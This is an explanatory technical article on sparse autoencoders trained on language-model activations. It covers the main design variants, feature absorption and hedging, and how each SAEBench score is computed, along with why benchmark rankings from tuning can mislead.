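# Tuning sparse autoencoders against SAEBench: which variants win, and how far the rankings can be trusted

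## Sparse autoencoders and the SAEBench suite

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. SAEs come in many designs and sizes, and researchers compare them largely through SAEBench, a public suite of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard.

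### What an SAE does to a model's activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE research, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Any information the model has computed about a word, such as that it names a country or begins with C, is encoded somewhere in those numbers.

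A single neuron's activation usually can't be interpreted on its own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the Anthropic study that did much to establish SAEs for language models, describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a pattern across many neurons) and letting the patterns overlap. Researchers call these properties features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

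Undoing that sum is feasible only if few features are present at a time, because there are more possible features than there are numbers to work from. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of several hundred SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, gives the example that a model will draw on the concept of relativity when the text is about Einstein and the concept of eggs when it is about omelettes, but probably won't draw on relativity for omelettes.

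An SAE uses this sparsity in two steps. Call the activation vector x. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero (the operation called ReLU):

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

The new vector z is usually much longer than x, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, one hidden unit of the SAE. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

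x̂ = Dz + b

Every column of the matrix D is the learned direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents fired, plus a constant. This x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights, over hundreds of millions of tokens or more, to shrink the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' activity multiplied by λ, a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. The original design used this penalty, but later designs get their sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of latents active. No one specifies the features in advance. A researcher works out what a latent might mean afterwards, from the text on which it fires. For example, Google DeepMind shows a latent that fires on idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

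SAEs of the same design differ mainly in dictionary size and L0. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 activates about one latent in 1,600 on a typical token.

Older papers use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the first "features" and the second "latents". The distinction matters because the dispute over SAE quality is about whether the latents match the features.

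### Why reconstruction was not enough

No list of a language model's true features exists, so researchers can't test an SAE by counting how many it has found. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE is working, as test loss does in most of machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Three years later, there is still no satisfactory measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is separate from recovering a particular underlying structure. Experimenters can check recovery on synthetic data, where they planted the features themselves.

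Everywhere else, researchers rely on proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that stand in for the quality nobody can observe. For some time, the dominant one was the sparsity-fidelity curve. To draw it, a team trains a design at several L0 levels, measures how faithful the reconstruction is at each level, and plots fidelity against L0. If a new design reconstructs better than the old one at the same L0, the team reports progress. The method requires few resources and no labelled data. It is also reasonable, because a dictionary that reconstructs badly must be missing something.

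Good reconstruction, however, does not guarantee a good dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an SAE of infinite width and an L0 of 1, which has one latent for every activation vector the model could produce. Each token activates exactly one latent, whose direction is that token's activation vector. Reconstruction is perfect and the SAE is as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing because it is a lookup table, in which "Canada" in one sentence and "Canada" in the next are unrelated entries.

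A milder version of the same problem occurs in SAEs of ordinary size. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Firing both on "short" is redundant, so the SAE can become sparser without reconstructing any worse by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. The sparsity-reconstruction curve improves, but the "starts with S" latent now fails to fire on "short", an exception nobody would guess from its other firings. This is called feature absorption, and a team that looks only at the curve will miss it.

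Experiments with known features have since made the case against the curve much stronger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and compared two SAEs held to an L0 of 5. They set the first SAE's directions by hand to match the true features, and its mean squared error was 4.88. They trained the second in the normal way, and its error was only 2.73, although its latents blended features whose firings were correlated. Anyone choosing by the curve would have rejected the correct SAE. The result depends on the L0 being too low, since the trained SAE learned the true features at an L0 of 11. How much this matters in practice depends on how many SAEs in real use are too sparse, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most of the common ones are.

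Too low an L0 can't be the full explanation, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features, a few common and most rare, as random directions in 100 dimensions, and gave their SAEs a matching dictionary size and L0. The reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. This setup is a crude stand-in for a language model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to Gemma. It still shows that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing most of the features.

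### What SAEBench contains

SAEBench predates both of those experiments but grew out of the same worry. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version on 10 December 2024, writing that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Because they had no single ideal score, they proposed a range of scores, emphasizing tasks that people might want an SAE for. Version 1.0 followed in March 2025, and the final paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

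In that final version, Karvonen and colleagues count eight scores and more than 200 released SAEs in seven variants. They counted seven scores and eight variants in an earlier draft, so older citations may disagree. One score is the usual measure of reconstruction. The others cover how easily another language model can describe what a latent responds to, how closely single latents match labelled concepts, how much absorption occurs, and whether editing a few latents changes one thing in the model without disturbing others. The suite has since grown, and the page for *SAE Bench*, the accompanying software package, now lists a second version of the test for labelled concepts.

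The released SAEs matter as much as the scores because they form a controlled grid. The seven variants are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka BatchTopK. The team trained each at three dictionary sizes, roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents (written 4k, 16k and 65k), and aimed for six L0 values at each size: 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Some variants can't set their L0 directly and only land near the target. The team did this for two models, Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, at layer 8, which gives 252 SAEs in total. The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so a difference between two cells of the grid should come from the variant, the size or the sparsity.

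The SAEBench website also shows scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that these are not directly comparable with the suite's own SAEs because Google DeepMind trained them on different data and for a different number of tokens. Training also affected the suite's own results. In the beta, ReLU SAEs seemed to show less absorption than newer designs, but after the team improved the ReLU training recipe, they showed the most. The team now attributes the earlier result to a large share of latents that never fired.

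The SAEBench paper says it is especially important to look at several layers of a model, but the controlled suite includes only one layer from each model.

### How a win can mislead

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method train several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many of the scores change with sparsity, so a difference measured at a single L0 may come from the sparsity level rather than the design. They also do not combine the eight scores into one number. The best SAE depends on the task, and any average would hide the trade-offs behind arbitrary weights. For example, a researcher who wants to edit a model's behavior by hand-picking a few latents has no reason to make the same trade-offs as one who wants the most faithful reconstruction.

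SAEBench's stated uses include measuring progress with new designs, choosing an SAE for a particular task, and tuning training hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training starts. Tuning demands the most of a proxy, because errors in the score also affect which of many settings is kept, whereas a score checked once at the end of a project only measures the result.

Trying a new variant also takes little money or time. In the discussion under the beta's announcement on the forum LessWrong (2024), Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of 16k width on Gemma-2-2B, one at each of six sparsity levels, costs about one dollar. Running the full suite on one SAE of that size takes a little under two hours on a consumer graphics card, after about three hours of setup that later runs can reuse. A small team can therefore test dozens of ideas. Chanin describes a pattern in which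 researchers change a sparsity penalty or an activation function and report a small gain on the proxies. Later work builds on whichever variant won, so if the gain was not real, the next several papers start from a mistake.

That can happen in three ways, the simplest of which is luck in selection. Suppose a team tries twenty settings that are equally good, and their scores are normally distributed around the same average. The best score will be, on average, nearly two standard deviations above that average, and it will look like a real improvement. How much this matters depends on the size of the noise relative to the real differences between settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, consider current benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish architectural improvements.

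A score can also change with a setting regardless of the autoencoder's quality. The most obvious candidate is L0, followed by dictionary size and training length. If a score rises with L0 for every design, a design run at a higher L0 than its rival gets a higher score for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison with new random seeds won't reveal the problem, because the advantage recurs in every run.

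Tuning can also fit a design to the particular tasks. The scores that need labelled concepts use a limited set of them, such as professions in short biographies, product categories in Amazon reviews and the first letters of words. A design tuned to do well on these at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B may really be better at them but have no advantage on other concepts or in another model.

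## How the autoencoder variants work

The seven variants in SAEBench's grid share most of their machinery. The ReLU encoder and decoder shown earlier are one case of a general form, in which a rule σ decides which latents fire:

p = Ex + c

z = σ(p)

x̂ = Dz + b

The entries of p are the pre-activations, one raw score per latent, and σ turns them into the activations z. The loss has a general form too:

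L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

S is some measure of how much the latents fire. Some variants add an auxiliary loss, L_aux, with its own weight α, mostly to bring back into use latents that never fire. Most variants are defined by their choice of σ, S and L_aux. Matryoshka also changes the first term of the loss.

A small example shows how much the choice of σ matters. An SAE has four latents and receives a batch of two tokens. Token A has pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 0, and token B has 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.

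| Rule | Kept on token A | Kept on token B | Average latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2.5 | 5, 4, 3 | none | 1.5 |

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

ReLU keeps every positive value, so it does little to make an SAE sparse. The sparsity comes mainly from the penalty S(z), which is the sum of the activations, or L1 norm. Researchers choose the penalty's weight, λ, and usually raise it gradually at the start of training; Karvonen and colleagues did so over the first 5,000 steps. No formula gives the L0 that a given λ will produce, so researchers have to try several values.

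Researchers would like to penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no usable gradient for training. The L1 norm does provide one, but it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number. Suppose a feature is present with strength 5 and a latent has exactly the right direction, with length one. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5. This effect is called shrinkage, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives it as one reason for dropping the L1 penalty.

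ReLU also handles weak scores poorly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. The 0.5 on token B might be such a case, in which case ReLU lets through a false alarm. Training can remove it by lowering the latent's constant in c by 0.5, but this also reduces a true 5 to 4.5.

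The L1 penalty can also fall without the activations becoming sparser. Halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one. A later version of the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, which makes the constraint unnecessary.

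### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK enforces sparsity through σ, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey (2013) used this method for image classification in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models, scaling up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK has no S or λ, and its main loss is ‖x − x̂‖², so no penalty shrinks the activations. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k.

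The trouble is dead latents. A latent that never makes the top k contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so training has no reason to change it and it stays out. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could end up dead, by which they mean silent for 10 million tokens. They made two changes. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent begins by looking for the direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, and let ê be an attempt to rebuild e using only the highest-scoring dead latents. Then

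L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

which gives the dead latents something to learn from, namely whatever the live ones have missed. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. A researcher training a TopK SAE therefore chooses k, the number of dead latents to use in ê and the weight α. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give 512 and 1/32 as the usual values for the last two.

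TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. In the example, it drops a score of 3 on token A but keeps a score of 1 on token B. Bussmann and colleagues proposed BatchTopK to fix this. It pools the scores from a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest, so the average is still k latents per token, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. In one of their trained SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, which carries little information.

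Pooling makes the latents that fire on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. Token B keeps one latent when batched with token A, but would keep two if batched with a copy of itself. This is tolerable in training, but a researcher using the autoencoder wants the same token in the same context to give the same latents every time. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which is the average of the smallest surviving activation in each of many batches. Any pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero. The other settings, including the auxiliary loss, are the same as for TopK.

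### JumpReLU

A finished BatchTopK SAE thus applies one threshold to all its latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent. If the pre-activation is above θᵢ, it passes through unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero. This solves ReLU's problem with weak scores, because a latent can ignore a 0.5 without turning a 5 into a 4.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replace the L1 norm with the actual number of active latents, ‖z‖₀, so there is no shrinkage:

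L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The thresholds are hard to train. Raising the threshold in the example from 2.5 to 2.6 changes nothing on either token, so the loss again has no slope. Averaged over a large amount of text, however, the loss does change smoothly, because somewhere in the text a few pre-activations lie between 2.5 and 2.6. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average loss with respect to θᵢ:

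(E[Iᵢ | pᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) × density of pᵢ at θᵢ, where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, and E[…] is an average over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. Iᵢ is roughly how much the latent reduces squared error by firing on such a token. If the reduction is less than λ, training raises the threshold and the latent stops firing there; if it is more, training lowers the threshold. λ therefore acts as a fixed penalty per active latent, and the other weights, as in TopK, are trained only for reconstruction.

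Hardly any token sits exactly at the threshold, so the method uses those within a window around it. The width of the window, the bandwidth ε, is the other setting to choose. A narrow window contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes tokens that are not borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001 for activations scaled to a standard size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso preferred 1.0 for both the bandwidth and the starting threshold on their synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, so the published value may not suit a new setup. The original JumpReLU recipe has no auxiliary loss. Its main inconvenience, as with ReLU, is that λ sets L0 only indirectly, which complicates comparisons with TopK.

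JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to produce a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these are often harder to interpret. In a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents, they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

### Gated, p-anneal and Matching Pursuit

Gated SAEs came shortly before JumpReLU and address the same fault. One part of the encoder determines whether a latent fires and another estimates how strongly, so that the first step need not distort the estimate. Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty, so the researcher still has to choose λ. They also need an auxiliary loss, though for a different reason than TopK does. Without it, the gating part would get no useful gradient. The original training recipe also restarts dead latents periodically. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a Gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE if the two parts of its encoder share their weights.

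P-anneal keeps the ReLU encoder and changes only the loss. Its sparsity penalty sums the p-th powers of the activations, with p starting at 1 (the ordinary L1 penalty) and falling towards 0 during training. Activations of 4 and 1 add 4 and 1 to the sum when p is 1, but 2 and 1 when p is 0.5. As p approaches 0, every active latent adds nearly the same amount regardless of its size, so the penalty approaches a count of active latents and should cause less shrinkage. The researcher chooses λ, the final p and how fast to lower p.

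Matching Pursuit SAEs are not in SAEBench's grid, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test them on synthetic data. Instead of using an encoder matrix, these SAEs find the latent whose direction best matches x, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on the remainder until they have done this k times. The main setting is k. Choosing latents one at a time is meant to avoid activating extra latents just because their directions are similar. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and x consists of the first one at strength 5. Scoring both by their match with x gives 5 and 4.5, so both look active. Matching Pursuit subtracts the first latent's contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the second latent then scores 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out an optional rule for stopping early, and never saw a dead latent in these SAEs. They also found that the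 more flexible search can improve reconstruction by fitting accidental overlaps between features.

### Why sparsity produces absorption and splitting

All these designs are trained to reconstruct well from few latents, which rewards absorption, as with "starts with S" and "short". Karvonen and colleagues give the example of "mammal" and "pig". Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE with a "pig" latent activates one fewer latent on each pig if it learns "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal".

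Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, prove that this really does lower the loss. Let m and g be the directions for "mammal" and "pig", at right angles and of length one. The activation is m + g for a pig and m for any other mammal. Now give the SAE two latents with a dial δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- The mammal latent looks for m − δg and writes m.
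- The pig latent looks for g and writes g + δm.

On another mammal, the mammal latent fires at 1 and the reconstruction is m, as it should be. On a pig, the mammal latent fires at 1 − δ and the pig latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)m + (g + δm) = m + g

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction error is the same with or without absorption. The L1 penalty on a pig is 2 − δ, which is smallest when δ = 1 and the mammal latent does not fire. If pigs occur at all, absorption therefore lowers the total loss for any λ above zero.

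The proof does not fix the length of the pig latent's direction, which grows with δ. If the penalty takes this length into account, its value on a pig is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ goes from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty to lower, but turning off the mammal latent frees a place among the k for another feature, which improves reconstruction. JumpReLU's loss adds λ for each active latent, so it falls by λ once the mammal latent drops below its threshold.

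SAEs do learn this solution in training. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they made the second feature fire only with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. In less tidy data, the effect was often partial. In a run where the second feature appeared without the first 5% of the time, the first latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

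They then looked for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B and found the "short" case in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, whose main "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the model's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on its own words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared once the team removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed information, at least for this word. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested.

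Splitting has the same cause but a milder result. In a larger dictionary, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may replace a single latent for "punctuation mark", since activating one specific latent is sparser than activating a general one plus a specific one. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma Scope, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l. They don't think this is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to recognize and together they cover the concept, without the hidden exceptions that absorption creates. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more worried about splitting. If the model uses the general concept of a punctuation mark, a dictionary without a latent for it is missing something real.

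Both problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for more special cases. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

### Matryoshka

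The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, tries to keep the general latents of a small dictionary inside a large one. It puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses several cut-off points m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full dictionary size. The first m latents make up a prefix, which has its own reconstruction:

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

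L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux, summed over m = m₁, m₂, …, mₙ

For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They choose the active latents with BatchTopK, once for the whole dictionary, and each prefix then uses whichever of these fall within it. (With a ReLU encoder, each prefix also gets its own sparsity penalty.)

To see how this affects absorption, suppose the mammal latent is in the first prefix and the pig latent comes later. On the word "pig", the first prefix can't use the pig latent, so it misses g. Its squared error is 1 if the mammal latent fires fully, 2 if the mammal latent is silent and m is missed too, and 1 + δ² in general. Every prefix that contains the mammal latent but not the pig latent adds this error to the loss, and an ordinary SAE has no such term. With one such prefix and an L1 penalty counted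 once, the total loss on a pig is 1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ). For small λ, this is lowest at δ = λ/2, whereas the ordinary SAE's loss was lowest at δ = 1.

The argument against splitting is similar. A short prefix doesn't have enough latents to give commas, periods and question marks one each, so a single punctuation latent uses its space better. Later latents add to what the earlier ones have reconstructed, so a comma latent only has to add whatever distinguishes a comma from other punctuation.

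Without absorption, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations less accurately. Both latents now fire on "pig", which leaves one fewer active latent for everything else on that token. The early latents also have to contribute to several reconstructions at once, so they can't be ideal for the full one. Bussmann and colleagues expected a loss of this kind. At an L0 of 40, their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for a BatchTopK SAE. Training also took about 50% longer with five prefixes.

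The mechanism works as described on data with known features. On a small tree of features, where a child could appear only with its parent, the ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues found stronger evidence by varying the settings on Gemma-2-2B. When they gave less weight to the short prefixes, the SAE preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK, but absorption rose. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but was clearly worse for preserving predictions and for interpretability. Absorption therefore changed with the weight and number of the nested losses, which is good evidence that those losses hold it down.

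The original version of the auxiliary loss trains all dead latents on the error of the full SAE, which is much smaller than the error of a short prefix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead train the dead latents of each prefix on that prefix's own error. On their synthetic data, this left fewer dead latents, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

Short prefixes have another drawback, which the reconstruction score does not measure. A short prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how narrow SAEs mix correlated features into one latent, which it calls hedging. The first prefix in the example has a mammal latent but no pig latent. If one mammal in five is a pig and the latent writes m, the average squared error over mammals is 0.2. Writing m + 0.2g instead adds a small error on other mammals but reduces the error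 on pigs, and the average falls to 0.16. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours a mammal latent with some of the pig feature mixed in. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one. Hedging can also occur when the features are correlated but neither implies the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. A large shift suggests that the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now have their own latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wide ones, though it was still above zero at 65,536. The shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, well within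 the range where hedging was strong. Chanin and colleagues therefore see Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. They report that adjusting the weights of the prefixes balances the two better but eliminates neither.

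## How each benchmark score is computed

SAEBench has a score for absorption but none for hedging, which favors Matryoshka SAEs. Its rankings also depend on the data and settings used to compute each score.

SAEBench computes loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning by putting altered activations back into the language model and evaluating its predictions. The other five scores need only stored activations, except automated interpretability, which also needs a second language model as a judge. All eight exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some released SAEs were trained without them.

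### Reconstruction and descriptions

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. The evaluator takes 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and runs the model on them in three ways: unchanged, with x̂ in place of x, and with zeros in place of x. Each run gives an average cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in next-token prediction. If these are H, H\* and H₀,

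loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0. If the loss is 2.5 for the unchanged model, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with zeros, the score is 9.8/10, or 0.98. Another SAE with a loss of 2.6 increases the loss by half as much but scores only 0.99, so small gaps near the top of the scale can reflect large differences in reconstruction. The same part of the suite also measures L0 (on 32,000 sequences), squared error, shrinkage and the share of latents that fire very often.

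Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. The evaluator draws 1,000 non-dead latents at random and records their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a public training corpus. For each latent, GPT-4o mini reads some of the sequences that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A judge model then gets that description and 14 new sequences in random order. Two contain some of the latent's strongest activations, two are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The judge predicts which sequences activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

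The ten random sequences usually won't activate a latent that fires rarely. A judge that always answered "none" would then be right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so a score of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. The test is also weighted towards strong activations, so a latent can do well even if its weak activations are unrelated to its description. The sample excludes dead latents, so having many of them doesn't lower an SAE's score. In support of the method, Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgments correlated with people's.

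### Sparse probing and sae-probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from a model's activations. In k-sparse probing, the probe uses only k SAE latents. If a probe can distinguish French text from text in other languages using one latent, that latent roughly represents "French".

The labels come from five datasets: professions in short biographies (Bias in Bios), product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, programming languages on GitHub, and topics in AG News. Karvonen and colleagues turn these labels into 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as "is this the biography of a nurse?", each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. They cut every text to 128 tokens. They also skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub text, since a license header could reveal the answer.

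The SAE encodes each text, and the evaluator averages each latent's activation over the tokens. The next step ranks the latents by

difference = mean activation on "yes" texts − mean activation on "no" texts

and keeps the top k. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, then learns the task from those k numbers. The score is its accuracy on the test texts, averaged over tasks. SAEBench runs k = 1, 2 and 5 and focuses on k = 1.

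The ranking step is crude because it depends on how large a latent's activations are, as well as how reliably they separate the two classes. Suppose one latent averages 10 on 30% of the "yes" texts and 0 on everything else, while another averages 2 on every "yes" text and 0 on every "no" text. Their mean activations differ between the classes by 3 and 2, so a probe with k = 1 uses the first latent. If the classes are equal in size, its accuracy is 65%, although the second latent would have given 100%. A probe with a larger k is less likely to miss the better latent. Karvonen and colleagues chose the rule because it is simple and earlier work had found it comparable to more complicated ones.

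The newer version, sae-probes, grew out of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a separate project that collected 113 yes-or-no datasets to test whether SAEs make better probes than standard methods do. The tasks are much more varied than in the original test. They include predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, whether a tweet is happy, and which sport an athlete plays. Prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

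Chanin contrasts these 113 datasets with the original five, but those five supply 35 tasks, so the number of tasks has only about tripled. The new tasks also overlap. Twenty-one concern common two-word phrases, such as "living room" or "credit card", and seven come from SAEBench itself.

The method differs in two other ways. Following most probing studies, Kantamneni and colleagues read the latents at the last token instead of averaging over the text. A latent that fires on every French word would show up in an average, but here it helps only if it is active at the end of the prompt. They also put an L1 penalty on the weights of the logistic regression. The evaluator tries ten penalty strengths and keeps the one that works best on held-out training data. With more than 128 training examples, which is the normal case, it uses a single split into 80% for training and 20% for validation, although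 this is usually called cross-validation. Smaller datasets get true cross-validation, in which each part takes a turn as the held-out data.

The original paper measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. SAEBench's version also gives accuracy and F1, which balances false alarms against misses, so a "sae-probes" score is ambiguous unless the paper names the metric. The accompanying package, SAE Probes, lets the evaluator choose k, the type of penalty and one of three conditions: normal, with few training examples, or with one answer much more common than the other. Its documentation recommends the normal condition for benchmarking.

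### Absorption

The absorption score detects cases like "short", where a specific latent has taken over part of a general one. It uses only one family of concepts, the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer. The data are all tokens in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, split 80% for training and 20% for testing.

For each letter, the evaluator trains a logistic regression on the model's activations. Its weights, scaled to length one, give a direction p that stands in for the model's feature for that letter, such as "starts with S". The evaluator then uses sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter. It adds a second latent if doing so improves the sparse probe's F1 by more than 0.03, and continues by the same rule up to ten latents. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital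 and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.

On each test token that the full probe classifies correctly, the evaluator adds up three quantities:

T = x · p, the amount of the letter direction in the model's activation

M = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the main latents

A = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the other latents that add to the letter direction

If M is at least as large as T, the main latents account for the whole feature and the token scores 0. Otherwise its score is

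absorption = A / (A + M)

This example scores three tokens with T = 10. On "short", the main latents are inactive and other latents supply 8, so the score is 1. On "snake", the main latents supply 6 and others supply 2, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. On "sun", the main latents supply 10.5, so the score is 0. The average is about 0.42. SAEBench plots one minus this average, here 0.58, so that higher is better, as in the other scores.

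Three settings determine which latents count towards A: a minimum cosine similarity with p, a minimum share of T, and a maximum number of latents. The current defaults are −1, 0 and the whole dictionary, so in practice they exclude nothing. The 2 on "snake" might come from one latent that has absorbed part of "starts with S", or from thirty latents that each overlap slightly with the S direction. Both cases produce the same score, although only the first is what people usually call absorption.

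The beta version counted a token only if the main latents failed to identify the letter and another latent supplied at least 40% of T, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. Under that rule, "snake" would score 0. Karvonen and colleagues loosened the rule because, in some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial or involved several absorbing latents. Absorption figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

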